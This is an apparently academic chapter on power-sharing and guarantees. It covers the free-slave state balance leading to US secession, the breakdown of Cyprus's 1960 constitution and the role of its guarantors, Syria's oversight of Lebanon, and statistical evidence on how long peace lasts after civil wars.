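Slaveholders had brought some ten thousand enslaved people to Missouri by 1818, according to *A Nation on the Move*. When the territory applied to become a state, no northern territory was ready to enter with it. Michigan had fewer than 9,000 people. Massachusetts instead gave up its detached northern district, which became the free state of Maine in March 1820. Missouri entered as a slave state in August 1821, bringing the count to 12 free states and 12 slave states.

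The Missouri Compromise also banned slavery north of latitude 36°30′ in the rest of the Louisiana Purchase, the land west of the Mississippi bought from France in 1803. In separate votes, the House accepted slavery in Missouri by a margin of three, over northern opposition, and then passed the ban easily, with many southerners in favour.

McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (1999), in *Congress and the Territorial Expansion of the United States*, argue that the South gave away far more than it gained in the Missouri Compromise of 1820. Over the next forty years Congress admitted three more slave states and six more free ones, and the land closed to slavery eventually produced still more free states. The loss seemed remote in 1820 because few white settlers lived on that land and a financial panic had just slowed the frontier's advance. But by Christmas 1837 Alabama's legislature was complaining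 that a "glance at the map" revealed the imbalance, and it wanted Texas annexed to correct it.

### California and Calhoun's demand, 1850

Texas joined the Union with permission to divide into as many as five states, which could have supplied southern senators for decades. Many Texans opposed division because they feared that a new state in the south-west, where there were few enslaved people, would abolish slavery on their border.

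The United States gained California and much of the present south-west by defeating Mexico in 1848. Gold then drew thousands of settlers without slaves to California, which applied to join the Union as a free state. No slave territory was ready to join with it.

Calhoun was dying, so another senator read his speech for him. Calhoun said that in 1790 the North and the South had eight states each and almost the same population. By 1840 the North had 2.4 million more people, and he expected it to have twenty states to the South's fourteen before 1860. He blamed Congress, which had closed about 1.2 million square miles to slaveholders and, he claimed, moved southern wealth north through tariffs. He conceded that the South would have had no reason to complain if the balance had been lost over time without Congress's interference. The laws he blamed included the one that set the Missouri Compromise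 line, which he had endorsed as a cabinet member, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Popular Sovereignty*.

Calhoun's speech, also published as *The Clay Compromise Measures*, demands equal access to the new territories, the return of people who had escaped slavery, and an end to antislavery agitation. It also calls for a constitutional amendment to restore the South's former power "of protecting herself". Calhoun did not spell out the amendment, but in writings published after his death he suggested two presidents, one from each section, each with a veto. This would have given the South a formal veto unaffected by population growth, replacing an informal one that weakened each time a free state was admitted without a matching slave state. If the North refused to settle, he wanted the sections to separate peacefully, and he named California as the test of the North's intentions.

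A week later William Seward of New York answered him in *Higher Law*, calling the supposed equilibrium "a mere conceit" because twelve of the thirteen original states had slavery when they adopted the Constitution. He added that slaveholders were a small minority even in the slave states. Seward's account of the history was more accurate. Northern states abolished slavery gradually, and New York did not finish until 1827, so the founders could not have balanced two settled blocs. But slaveholders had come to rely on the veto, and losing it could alarm them whether or not anyone had designed it.

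Congress admitted California, and free states then outnumbered slave states 16 to 15. In return the South got a stronger fugitive slave law, and Congress left slavery undecided in the territories of Utah and New Mexico.

### Kansas and Nebraska, 1854

Southern politicians could still look for new land further south or try to repeal the Missouri line. The United States tried twice to acquire Cuba from Spain. In 1854 Stephen Douglas, a Democratic senator from Illinois, wanted southern support for a northern railway route to the Pacific. His Kansas-Nebraska Act repealed the Missouri line and let settlers in both territories decide whether to allow slavery. Its supporters expected Nebraska to be free and Kansas to allow slavery. If Kansas had entered first, there would again have been 16 free and 16 slave states.

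The Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854 turned northern voters against the Democrats, who lost so many House seats that autumn that they could no longer get Kansas admitted as a slave state. The Act's opponents formed the Republican Party. Congress admitted Minnesota in 1858 and Oregon in 1859, both as free states, and the free states' lead grew to 18 to 15.

### Weingast's argument and the election of 1860

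The political scientist Barry Weingast argues in *Political Stability and Civil War*, a 1998 chapter, that the Senate veto held the Union together. The Constitution already protected slavery in other ways, such as leaving property law to the states, but he thinks these protections would have failed against a determined antislavery majority. The veto meant that such a majority could not pass antislavery laws. Most northern politicians therefore saw no point in damaging themselves politically by attacking slavery, and slaveholders had no reason to secede. The bargain was self-enforcing because neither section had to trust the other's good intentions.

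The balance between free and slave states in the Senate could last only while Congress kept admitting new slave states. Weingast (2002), in *American Civil War Project*, gives two reasons why these admissions stopped. The cotton boom raised the price of enslaved people until slavery was no longer profitable in the remaining western lands. Mass immigration also enlarged the North, so the voters who decided national elections became less sympathetic to the South.

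The balance between free and slave states in the Senate had never extended to presidential elections. Each state has as many presidential electors as it has senators and representatives combined, so the more populous free states had 183 of the 303 electors in 1860, and a candidate needed 152 to win. Abraham Lincoln, the Republican candidate, won with about 40 percent of the popular vote and almost no southern support. He promised to leave slavery alone where it existed but to stop it from spreading.

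Weingast sees this as a commitment problem. Lincoln might have kept his word, but he could not bind the next president, and a ban on slavery's expansion meant that the South would gain no new senators to restore its veto. Eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded.

### Did the rule govern admissions?

The admissions of Arkansas in 1836 and Michigan in 1837 support Weingast's argument that balance reassured both sections. If it did, Congress should have admitted paired states without a sectional fight. McCarty and colleagues found that members divided by party in the recorded votes on these admissions, although the same Congress divided by region on the slave trade in Washington.

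The later admissions do not fit the balance rule. Under that rule, southerners should have resisted every new free state after California broke the balance. But when Minnesota applied, they mainly tried to limit its House seats until the next census. Oregon is even harder to explain, since no plausible slave state was waiting to join. Glassman's *Beyond the Balance Rule* shows that southern Democrats voted 42 to 18 to admit Oregon, while Republicans voted 71 to 15 against. Glassman concludes that the balance rule does not fully explain how states entered the Union.

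McCarty and colleagues also doubt that anyone made the South a credible commitment. In their view, Congress did not make one, because the Missouri line would eventually give the free states a majority, and it could not have made one, because settlers moved where they liked and then demanded statehood.

*Analytic Narratives Revisited* (Bates, Greif and colleagues, 2000), which Weingast co-wrote, replies to a different group of critics that the important part of the model is the veto, not how members voted in Congress. That helps with Arkansas and Michigan, where members could vote with their party because the veto was secure, but not with 1820, when southern members voted for a line that would eventually end their veto. A better defence is that settlement of the western territories was slow, so the compromise protected slavery for about as long as the politicians who made it could expect to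 be in office.

Bates and colleagues also argue that the theory explains why Democratic leaders repealed the Missouri line, which the researchers consider the party's biggest blunder since 1828. In their account, the leaders had to restore the balance and did not foresee how northern voters would react. But the railway bargain gave Douglas a motive unrelated to balance. Both motives may have mattered, since southern members were unlikely to trade their votes for a repeal they did not want.

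In *Rational Choice History*, a review of the book containing Weingast's chapter, the social theorist Jon Elster (2000) attacked this style of explanation as "a case of excessive ambition". He objected to treating large groups as if each were one calculating person, and to assuming their beliefs and aims instead of documenting them. "The South" illustrates the problem because about a third of the people in the slave states were enslaved and had no wish to protect slavery, and the white leaders of those states disagreed about whether to secede.

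Levi and Weingast, in *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies*, accept that the model's central claim cannot be tested directly because the balance rule existed only once, but they think scholars can still test the model's other implications. State admissions are one such test, and the results are mixed. Bates and colleagues add that a theory has failed if it must rely too often on forces outside the model. Weingast's account of the 1850s relies heavily on such forces, namely cotton prices, immigration and the collapse of a party system. The model is better at explaining why a veto would reassure slaveholders than at explaining why they lost it.

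### Secession as preventive action

Secession was preventive action if southern leaders left because they expected their position to weaken. Calhoun had reasoned this way in 1850, when he compared the South's position with the one he forecast for the end of the decade and warned that a settlement put off might never be possible. The North had 18 states by 1860, not the 20 he forecast, but he was right that the South's position would weaken.

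The timing of secession also fits the bargaining model, in which a declining party can live with a gradual loss of strength but may fight to avoid a sudden one. The free states' share of the House barely changed during the 1850s, but the presidency changed hands in a single election, along with the veto and control of federal appointments. Seven states of the lower South seceded before Lincoln took office.

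Slavery was in no immediate legal danger. If all the southern senators had stayed, the Republicans would have been a minority in the Senate. A constitutional amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so the 15 slave states could have blocked abolition until the Union had 60 states. If the four slave states that stayed in the Union had abolished slavery themselves, the other 11 could have blocked an amendment only until there were 44 states. Fear of this slow decline is consistent with preventive action, but because the danger was distant, the haste of 1860 is harder to explain as calculation. Southern leaders could have waited for the next election, as losing parties normally do.

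Oregon's admission also fits this reading poorly. Less than two years before the first secession, most southern Democrats in the House voted to admit it, which widened the free states' lead in the Senate. They seem to have relied on the Democratic Party, which then controlled the presidency and the Senate, more than on the balance of states. If so, the shock in 1860 was the party's defeat, and the balance of states mattered mainly because southerners had no other protection left.

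The slave states did not all respond in the same way. Virginia, North Carolina, Tennessee and Arkansas seceded only after fighting began in April 1861, so fear of future weakness explains their decision less well. Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky and Missouri never left, although they belonged to the same declining section. Slaveholders were also growing richer as the price of enslaved people rose. That gave them more to lose, but it may also have persuaded some that a separate cotton-exporting country would prosper, much as oil encouraged southern leaders in Yemen.

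Preventive action therefore describes the first seven secessions well, if the feared loss includes the presidency and the party alliance as well as Senate seats. Secession failed to prevent these losses. When southern members left Congress, the Republicans gained the majority they had lacked, and Kansas entered as a free state in January 1861. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, when the Union had 36 states.

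## Cyprus, and whether outside guarantors can hold a settlement in place

Unlike the slave states, Turkish Cypriots had outside powers pledged to defend their share of government. When Cyprus became independent from Britain in August 1960, its constitution divided nearly every public office between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, and Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the arrangement by treaty. Joint government lasted little more than three years.

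### The 1960 constitution

Most Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece (*enosis*), and in 1955 some of them began an armed revolt against the British to get it. Turkish Cypriot leaders feared Greek rule and demanded partition. The settlement banned both union and partition. According to Papastylianos in *The role of “smallness” in the Cyprus constitutional breakdown of 1963*, the Greek and Turkish governments negotiated its main terms in secret, without any Cypriots present, and approved them at Zurich in February 1959. Archbishop Makarios and Fazil Küçük, who led the two communities, accepted the terms in London that month and later became president and vice-president.

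Country Studies' *1960 Constitution* gives the shares and the census figures.

| | Greek Cypriots | Turkish Cypriots |
|---|---|---|
| Population, 1960 | 77% | 18% |
| House of Representatives | 35 seats | 15 seats |
| Council of Ministers | 7 | 3 |
| Civil service | 70% | 30% |
| Army | 60% | 40% |

In proportion to population, the House would have had about 40 Greek Cypriot and 10 Turkish Cypriot members. The president had to be a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto laws and cabinet decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Tax laws, changes to the electoral law and laws on town government needed separate majorities among the Greek and the Turkish Cypriot members. Eight Turkish Cypriots could therefore defeat a tax that the other 42 members supported. If only three Turkish Cypriot members voted, two could defeat it, as Makarios (1963) complained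 in *Suggested Measures for Facilitating the Smooth Functioning of the State*.

Each community also elected its own chamber to run religion, education and culture. The settlement thus had all of Lijphart's elements except strict proportionality, because it overrepresented the minority. It was also exceptionally rigid, since nobody could lawfully amend the basic articles, which contained the main shares and vetoes, even if both communities agreed.

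### Three years of deadlock

The civil service caused the most argument. Turkish Cypriots wanted their 30 percent of posts immediately. Greek Cypriots pointed to a clause that applied the ratio only as far as practicable, and Makarios wrote that for many posts no qualified Turkish Cypriot could be found. Turkish Cypriot members retaliated by voting down tax laws, and for several months the state had no tax legislation. It ended up with three income tax systems, one for each community and one for people who were not citizens.

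The ministers then disagreed about how to organize the army. The seven Greek Cypriots outvoted the three Turkish Cypriots and chose fully mixed units. Küçük would accept mixed battalions but wanted separate companies within them. In October 1961 he vetoed the plan, the only time he used that power, according to Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown*. Makarios replied that the country could not afford an army anyway. Each community developed paramilitary forces instead, so Turkish Cypriots never received the 40 percent share of the army that might have protected them best.

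The longest quarrel concerned the five largest towns, where the constitution called for separate Greek and Turkish councils, subject to review within four years. Greek Cypriots feared that separate councils would prepare the way for partition, while Turkish Cypriots feared that if they gave up one guarantee, they would lose others. Many streets were mixed, so nobody could draw a sensible boundary. Küçük proposed measuring the frontages and assigning each street to whichever community owned the greater length.

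In December 1962 the two sides came close to a compromise. Papastylianos recounts in *The Causes of the 1963 Constitutional Breakdown* that the Turkish Cypriots accepted a one-year trial of joint councils, with generous funds for their community, but Küçük reversed this at the next meeting. British and American diplomats attributed the reversal to Turkey's new ambassador. A week after the near-agreement, Greek Cypriot members voted against extending the old law on towns, and the government then appointed its own boards to run them. The Turkish Cypriot chamber passed a law to keep the Turkish councils going.

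In April 1963 the constitutional court annulled both measures, which left the dispute unresolved. The court's neutral president, the German jurist Ernst Forsthoff, resigned in May. One explanation is that Makarios had said he would not follow the court's rulings, but in his letter Forsthoff complained instead that detectives had been following his assistant.

### The thirteen points and the fighting

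On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen amendments. They would have abolished the vetoes and the separate majorities, merged the town councils, courts and police forces, and gradually cut the Turkish Cypriot share of the civil service and armed forces to match their share of the population. In return, the vice-president would have stood in when the president was away. Mallinson (2024) writes that the British Foreign Office encouraged the proposals, although Britain had guaranteed the constitution they would have changed.

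Turkey rejected the whole list. On 21 December, after police killed two Turkish Cypriots, fighting broke out. According to figures Papastylianos cites, it had killed 136 Turkish Cypriots and 30 Greek Cypriots by 1 January. About 25,000 Turkish Cypriots, a quarter of the community, fled their villages for armed enclaves. Turkish Cypriot officials left the government, and Greek Cypriots ran it alone. It is not entirely clear how far the officials left by choice. Galo Plaza, who became the United Nations (UN) mediator, noted in his *Report of the United Nations Mediator on Cyprus to the Secretary-General* (1965) that the barricades would have kept them from their offices in any case.

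The two communities still explain the collapse differently. In the Greek Cypriot account, foreign governments imposed an unworkable constitution, and Makarios tried to repair it. The Government of Cyprus's *The Cyprus Question a brief introduction* adds that Turkish Cypriot leaders pressed their people to move into enclaves as a step towards partition. In the Turkish account, given in the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Why and How Did the 1960 Order Collapse?*, Greek Cypriots treated independence as a means of achieving union with Greece and destroyed the partnership by force. Plaza reports that Turkish Cypriot leaders blamed the deadlocks on the Greek Cypriots' refusal to honour the constitution.

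The amendments would have ended real deadlocks over taxes and towns, but they would also have removed most of the protections that did not depend on the majority's goodwill. The right to stand in for an absent president was little compensation. Both leaderships had accepted the republic as second best. The thirteen points did not mention the ban on *enosis*, which Country Studies identifies as the Greek Cypriots' main objection to the settlement. On the Turkish Cypriot side, Küçük had abandoned a workable compromise on the towns, and by January 1964 Turkish Cypriot representatives were asking for physical separation.

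### Design or attitudes?

Papastylianos argues that scholars blame the constitution's design and foreign origin too much. The constitution left some questions for Cypriots to settle later, such as how to organise the army and whether to keep separate towns. Such gaps can give trust time to develop, but in Cyprus they produced crises, he thinks, because the leaders acted as champions of their communities rather than as public officials. Greek Cypriots saw the constitution as an imposition, while Turkish Cypriots saw it as the safeguard of their status.

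His best evidence comes from before independence. The drafters agreed to call Cyprus a republic but left out the word "democratic" because it might imply majority rule, so the disagreement about the nature of the state began before the deadlocks. The near-agreement of December 1962 also supports him, since the text clearly left room for a compromise.

But the design encouraged these attitudes. Only Greek Cypriots elected the president and only Turkish Cypriots the vice-president, so neither man needed votes from the other community, which is the problem Horowitz describes. Papastylianos suggests that binding decisions by neutral judges might have resolved some disputes. That seems optimistic, given how little the court's rulings on the towns achieved. His argument convincingly corrects accounts that consider only the text, but we cannot tell from Cyprus how the same leaders would have behaved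 under electoral rules that made them seek votes from both communities.

### A mismatch from the start

Population change cannot explain the breakdown. Makarios objected that the quotas ignored the true ratio of Greeks to Turks, which he gave as 81.14 to 18.86. The 1960 census, as reported in Plaza, counted 442,521 Greek Cypriots, 104,350 Turkish Cypriots, 3,628 Armenians and 2,708 Maronites. These figures give exactly Makarios's ratio if the Greek total includes the Armenians and Maronites, who had chosen to vote with the Greek community, and the calculation leaves out British and other residents. The gap he complained about in 1963 had therefore existed when he took office.

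The gap could hardly have widened much since. Even if the Greek Cypriot population had grown a percentage point a year faster than the Turkish Cypriot one, the Turkish Cypriot share would have fallen by less than half a point in three years. Cyprus is therefore a poor example of a community outgrowing a fixed quota. The quotas never matched what the communities could have won without outside help, and most Greek Cypriots had never willingly agreed to them.

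The settlement looks less lopsided if strength includes foreign backing. In the earlier model, where war destroys a fifth of what the sides are dividing, a community with a 70 percent share gains by fighting only if its chance of winning exceeds 87.5 percent. Greek Cypriots outnumbered Turkish Cypriots by more than four to one, so they might have expected odds that good in a local war. If Turkey intervened, they would probably lose. Whether the 70:30 split was safe depended on what Greek Cypriot leaders thought Turkey would do.

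### What the guarantors promised and what they did

Under the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960), Cyprus promised to respect its constitution and not to unite with any other state. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed its independence and the basic articles of its constitution. If anyone broke the terms, the three powers had to consult each other. If they could not act together, each could act alone "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" created by the treaty.

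The treaty did not name anyone to decide whether a breach had occurred, or make clear whether "action" included invasion. It also protected terms that no one could lawfully revise, so a Cypriot government that wanted different shares had to persuade three foreign states or defy them. Papastylianos suggests the outside guarantee also relieved Cypriots of the need to develop shared rules of their own. The most obvious weakness was that two of the three guarantors were each the patron of one community.

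When fighting began in December 1963, British troops separated the two sides in Nicosia, the capital, along what became known as the Green Line. Britain did not want to police the island for long and joined the United States in proposing a NATO force, but Makarios preferred the UN, whose Security Council authorised a peacekeeping force in March 1964. Greece helped to arm the Greek Cypriots and secretly sent thousands of soldiers. Turkey's treaty contingent left its barracks and did not return. President Lyndon Johnson warned Turkey in June not to invade, but in August the Turkish air force bombed Greek Cypriot positions and villages. None of the guarantors restored the 1960 constitution.

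In November 1967 Greek Cypriot forces under the Greek general George Grivas attacked two Turkish Cypriot areas and killed more than twenty people. Turkey threatened to invade. The American envoy Cyrus Vance negotiated an agreement to end the crisis, and Greece recalled Grivas and withdrew most of its troops above the treaty limit. Turkey's threat had restrained Greece, its fellow guarantor, with the help of the United States, which was not a guarantor. The agreement reduced the danger of war, but Turkish Cypriots did not get their government posts back.

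On 15 July 1974 Greece's military government organised a coup against Makarios and replaced him with Nikos Sampson, a militant supporter of *enosis*. Greece had overthrown the government it had promised, as a guarantor, to protect. Turkey asked Britain, which had two military bases on the island, to act jointly, but Britain declined. Turkish troops landed on 20 July. Within days both Sampson and the Greek military government had fallen. In August the Turkish army advanced again, which left it holding more than a third of the island. Most Greek Cypriots in the north fled south, and most Turkish Cypriots in the south later moved north.

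A Turkish Cypriot text in The Spectator (1978) says Turkey intervened "under her Treaty Rights". The July landing is easier to defend on these grounds than the August advance, because the coup had failed by August. MDWiki's *Treaty of Guarantee (1960)* reports that defenders of the intervention also argue it did not change the state of affairs, because the communities were already living apart. That separation may explain why restoring the old constitution would have been difficult, but the treaty allowed a guarantor to act alone only to restore it. Turkey instead protected one community in a separate territory, where its troops remain.

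Turkey had few landing craft in 1964 but had built more by 1974, which made it better able to invade. But Greek Cypriot leaders had some reason to doubt that it ever would, because it had threatened to invade in 1964 and 1967 and held back both times.

### Syria in Lebanon, 1990–2005

Cyprus had three guarantors who disagreed, whereas Lebanon after its civil war had one dominant outside power. Bahout (2016) writes in *The Unraveling of Lebanon's Taif Agreement* that the agreement's foreign sponsors accepted a Syrian protectorate over the country and wanted, in exchange, Syria's cooperation in the Arab–Israeli peace process that began at Madrid in 1991.

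Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, kept the peace in Lebanon by giving rival communities different roles. Rafik Hariri, a Sunni prime minister with Saudi backing, ran the country's reconstruction. Hezbollah, a Shia party with its own armed force, fought Israel in the occupied south. Hezbollah's attacks tended to increase when Syria's negotiations with Israel stalled. Parliament approved Hariri's projects more easily when Syria was on good terms with Saudi Arabia, France or the United States.

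Christians and Muslims still held equal numbers of seats, as Taif required, but Syria made many of the important decisions. In 1998 the army commander, Emile Lahoud, became president and Hariri lost the premiership. According to Bahout, few analysts doubted that Assad's son Bashar had decided both. If a Lebanese community had controlled the others in this way, the settlement would count as having broken down through takeover, and the same description is reasonable when a foreign government is in control.

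Foreign support for Syria's role in Lebanon faded after the attacks of September 2001 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In September 2004 the UN Security Council called for Syria to withdraw and for Hezbollah to disarm. After a bomb killed Hariri in February 2005, large crowds demanded that Syria leave, and its troops withdrew that April.

Open rivalry between Sunni and Shia parties followed. In May 2008 Hezbollah gunmen seized mainly Sunni districts of west Beirut after a government decision that Hezbollah opposed. By 2016 the presidency was vacant and parliament had been paralysed for about three years. Bahout attributes much of this disorder to the loss of Syria as the outside power regulating the system. But he also says Syria started crises that it was then asked to resolve, so the quiet years are weak evidence that Lebanon needed Syria.

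The equal division of seats survived Syria's withdrawal in 2005, and Lebanon did not return to full civil war, so the division did not depend entirely on Syrian troops. But Syria had let Hezbollah keep its weapons when other militias gave up theirs, and Syria's departure left Hezbollah much better armed than the other Lebanese parties. In 2008 Hezbollah used force to get its way in a dispute over government policy.

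### Why guarantors are hard to find

A guarantor has to care enough about a settlement to defend it, but a state that cares that much usually favours one side. Greece and Turkey both cared strongly about Cyprus and took opposite sides. Britain was more detached, but it cared mainly about its bases and would not fight for the constitution. Syria had enough interest in Lebanon to stay for fifteen years after the war, and it governed in its own interest. Outsiders can also have too little at stake to stop a massacre, as the small UN force in Rwanda showed in 1994.

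Doubt about whether a guarantor will act can be as damaging as having no guarantor. In the earlier example, where the chance of winning swings from 0.1 to 0.9, any penalty over 0.22 would deter the rising party if it were certain to be imposed. But if the penalty is 0.30 and the rising party thinks the guarantor will act only two times in three, the expected penalty falls to 0.20, and the rising party again does better by fighting. The declining party can make the same calculation and may attack first.

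A guarantor can also lose its reasons for involvement while the settlement stays the same. The United States accepted Syria's control of Lebanon when it wanted Syrian help with the peace process, and opposed that control after American aims in the region changed. Neither decision had much to do with how Lebanese communities were sharing power. A more neutral overseer with legal powers, such as the international official who can impose laws in Bosnia, avoids some of these problems but still depends on foreign governments that may lose interest.

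Statistical studies are more encouraging. Besides Walter's findings on security guarantees, the strongest quantitative evidence concerns peacekeepers. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna found that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is harder to keep, so their success can't be explained by easier cases. After allowing for this, she found that their presence cuts the risk of renewed war by more than half. Missions that relied on the parties' consent did about as well as those with authority to use force. This suggests that outsiders help largely by monitoring and reassuring the sides, which does not require the power to defeat them.

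Peacekeepers differ from guarantors with a treaty right to intervene, however, and a country can avoid war without keeping its division of power. Cyprus has had UN peacekeepers since 1964 and no major fighting since 1974. By Fortna's measure, the past half-century looks like a success, but Greek and Turkish Cypriots have not governed together at any time in that period. The statistics therefore support outside help as a way to prevent war, but provide much less evidence on whether it can preserve a minority's share of government for decades.

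### The current talks

UN-sponsored talks have long aimed at a federation of two zones. President Nikos Christodoulides of the Republic of Cyprus and the Turkish Cypriot leader Tufan Erhurman met the UN envoy, Maria Angela Holguin, on 9 November 2026 and agreed to open two more crossing points between the zones, according to Cyprus Mail's *‘An important step’ towards ‘the ultimate goal’, Christodoulides says of tripartite* (2026). In August, Holguin had called such confidence-building measures an "indispensable condition" for an enlarged meeting, which would include the three guarantor states.

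The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants full negotiations to resume before his term ends on 31 December, according to Cyprus Mail's *Guterres aims for resumption of Cyprus negotiations ‘before end of term’* (2026). They had not resumed by 8 December, when Cyprus Mail's *Guterres to meet Christodoulides, Erhurman separately before trilateral meeting* (2026) reported that he would meet both leaders in New York on 10 December.

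The Treaty of Guarantee is still one of the hardest subjects to negotiate. At the last full talks, in Crans-Montana, Switzerland, in 2017, Greek Cypriots wanted to end the guarantors' right to intervene and wanted Turkish troops to leave. Turkey and the Turkish Cypriots were unwilling to give up both protections entirely, and the talks collapsed.

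## What the statistics show about settlements after civil wars

A widely used dataset lists Cyprus among its best examples of power-sharing from 1975 to 2010. It includes the offices reserved under the 1960 constitution because that constitution was still legally in force, although Turkish Cypriots had left the government years earlier. *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building* (Sambanis 2020), a review for the Economic Research Forum, points out the error. There are so few settlements to study that a handful of such errors can change a result.

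### Measuring how long peace lasts

Most researchers measure the time from the signing of a settlement, or the end of the fighting, until war resumes. They stop observing on a fixed date and treat a peace that still holds then as having lasted at least that long. They use these times to estimate the hazard, the chance that war will resume in a given month if it has not already. A hazard ratio of 0.5 for a feature means that settlements with it have half the monthly risk of otherwise similar settlements without it.

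Researchers disagree about what counts as war. Cammett and Malesky (2012), in *Power Sharing in Postconflict Societies*, include only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019), in *Power-sharing*, require 25 battle deaths in a year, and count renewed fighting as a new war only if it follows at least two years without fighting.

Estimates of how often war returns also depend on the method. Yılmaz (2007), in *Breaking the Cycle of “Civil” Violence*, counted 144 civil wars that had ended since 1945 and found that 77 had resumed by the end of 2004. Wucherpfennig (2011), in *Endogenizing Power-Sharing After Ethnonationalist Civil War*, counted ethnic groups instead of wars and found that about one in four fought again within ten years.

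All these measures record only the return of war, so they miss settlements that end in a bloodless takeover or a walkout.

### Promises and practice

Many terms in peace agreements never take effect. Bormann and colleagues cite a study by Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson, who found that the parties carried out about 75 percent of political pacts, 55 percent of territorial pacts and 34.5 percent of military pacts. Military pacts, which leaders carried out least often, may protect a weaker group best.

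Leaders also share power where no rule requires it. The Swiss constitution does not require a grand coalition, but Swiss parties form one. A researcher who identifies cases only from constitutions and treaties would therefore leave out Switzerland and include Cyprus.

Bormann and colleagues used two sources. One records formal rules, such as reserved seats, vetoes and regional police powers, in 180 countries from 1975 to 2010. In the other, Ethnic Power Relations, experts judged which ethnic groups actually held executive power each year, not counting token ministers.

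### Does the number of guarantees matter?

Hartzell and Hoddie tested their argument for overlapping guarantees on 38 negotiated settlements, 15 of which had ended in renewed war. They found that peace tended to last longer when a settlement covered more of their four areas. Cammett and Malesky extended the list to 53 settlements and followed them until June 2010, by which time 25 had failed.

In the larger sample, each additional kind of guarantee had a hazard ratio of about 0.52. A settlement with three kinds would therefore face roughly a quarter of the risk that a settlement with one kind faces. But the margin of error is wide, and the published standard error is consistent with a true ratio from about 0.3 to 0.9.

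| Guarantee | Settlements that included it | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Political, of any kind | 43 | 47% |
| Military | 31 | 42% |
| Territorial | 27 | 41% |
| Economic | 24 | 39% |

These groups overlap because the average settlement had between two and three kinds of guarantee. Only one of the 53 had no power-sharing, and it failed after 25 months. The data therefore allow a comparison between settlements that share power in more ways and those that share it in fewer, but they provide almost no evidence on whether sharing power works better than not sharing it.

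Cammett and Malesky also divided political power-sharing into six parts. Only closed-list proportional representation, in which people vote for a party and cannot choose among its candidates, had a detectable benefit. It went with a 57 percent lower risk of war (a hazard ratio of 0.43), but this result is statistically significant only by a looser standard than usual. Proportional quotas for civil service jobs went with a 76 percent higher risk, although this could easily be chance.

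### Which institutions seem to help

In *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (2016), Gates, Graham and colleagues divided institutions into three types. Inclusive institutions bring groups into the central government, and dispersive ones give power to regions. Constraining institutions, such as independent courts and guaranteed civil liberties, limit what any government may do to its people. In their global data, only constraining institutions made civil war less likely to start or return. They reason that these institutions protect ordinary people, who then have less cause to join a revolt, while the other two types mainly benefit leaders.

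The finding does little to support guaranteed shares in government, because an independent court does not give any group such a share. It has more in common with the power-dividing that Roeder and Rothchild recommend. But *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint* (Strøm, Gates and colleagues, 2017) reports that constraining institutions are rare in countries with a current or recent civil war and closely associated with electoral democracy. The benefit may partly come from other features of democracies, and there are few post-war cases to test this.

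In *Consociational Democracy and Postconflict Peace* (2005), Binningsbø studied 118 post-war societies between 1985 and 2002 and found that peace was more likely to last with proportional representation and regional autonomy. Grand coalitions seldom had a clear effect, and in some of her tests they were associated with more war. Yılmaz found that decentralisation was the only political institution she studied that reduced the risk of renewed war, while minority vetoes seemed to increase it.

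Bormann and colleagues suggest that some of these results conflict because inclusion has two opposite effects. They first estimated how much inclusive rules increased the number of ethnic groups in government, and then how much wider inclusion changed the chance of war. The rules made governments more inclusive, but inclusion had no clear effect on ethnic civil war as a whole.

Separating wars between partners in government from rebellions by excluded groups revealed a pattern. Where more groups shared power, the partners were more likely to fight each other, but excluded groups were less likely to rebel. Going from no inclusive rules to the fullest set raises the yearly chance of infighting by an estimated 0.023 percentage points and lowers the chance of rebellion by an estimated 0.017 points. Both changes are very small and rest on only 15 wars of the first type and 35 of the second.

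Even so, the direction fits Roessler's account of coups and rebellions in weak states. It also helps explain why both critics and defenders of power-sharing can find supporting evidence. Critics can cite Lebanon in 1975, where the partners fought each other, and defenders can cite excluded groups elsewhere that stopped rebelling once they had a share of power.

The rules had little effect beyond what leaders did in practice. Bormann and colleagues also tested the reverse, that practice affected war by changing the rules, and found that almost none of its effect came that way. The number of guarantees in a treaty may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of war unless someone has checked whether leaders are following them.

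### Why a useful settlement can look harmful

Governments often share power when they expect trouble, so simple comparisons between cases with and without power-sharing can make it look more dangerous than it is.

Suppose 100 civil wars have ended in fragile conditions and 100 in calmer ones, and that sharing power reduces the chance of another war by a quarter in both settings. Leaders try it in 80 of the fragile cases but only 20 of the calmer ones.

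| | Wars that return with power-sharing | Wars that return without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile conditions | 36 of 80 (45%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Calmer conditions | 3 of 20 (15%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All cases | 39 of 100 (39%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

On its own, the bottom row gives the false impression that power-sharing causes war. Researchers could correct this by comparing similarly fragile cases, but they can rarely measure fragility well enough. Much of it depends on things like mistrust between commanders, which no dataset records.

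Wucherpfennig tried to account for this hidden fragility. He studied 91 ethnic groups whose wars had ended by 1995, 30 of which held a better position in the state after the war than before. In a standard analysis, this improvement appeared to make no difference to whether war returned within ten years. He then modelled gains in position and renewed war together, so that the same unmeasured causes could affect both. The unmeasured causes that made a gain more likely also seemed to make renewed war more likely, with a correlation of 0.78. After this adjustment, groups that had gained were much less likely to return to war.

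The estimated benefit was at least as large as that of a government victory. This is relevant to a long dispute about whether to let one side win. Monica Toft, a political scientist, has argued that victories, especially by rebels, produce a longer peace than negotiated settlements. But a negotiated settlement usually leaves two armed sides that can still fight, so it starts with a higher risk of renewed war. In Wucherpfennig's data, every rebel victory also improved the group's position in the state, so some of the benefit of winning may come from gaining a share of power.

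An estimate that changes from no effect to a large one in a sample of 91 depends heavily on the statistical assumptions. Wucherpfennig's later study, *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, uses 29,734 yearly observations of ethnic groups from 1946 to 2017, with 221 outbreaks of fighting. It also models the decision to share power. The government considers how a group might respond before choosing whether to include it, and the group then chooses whether to fight. Power-sharing reduced conflict on average, and a standard analysis understated the reduction by almost 20 percent.

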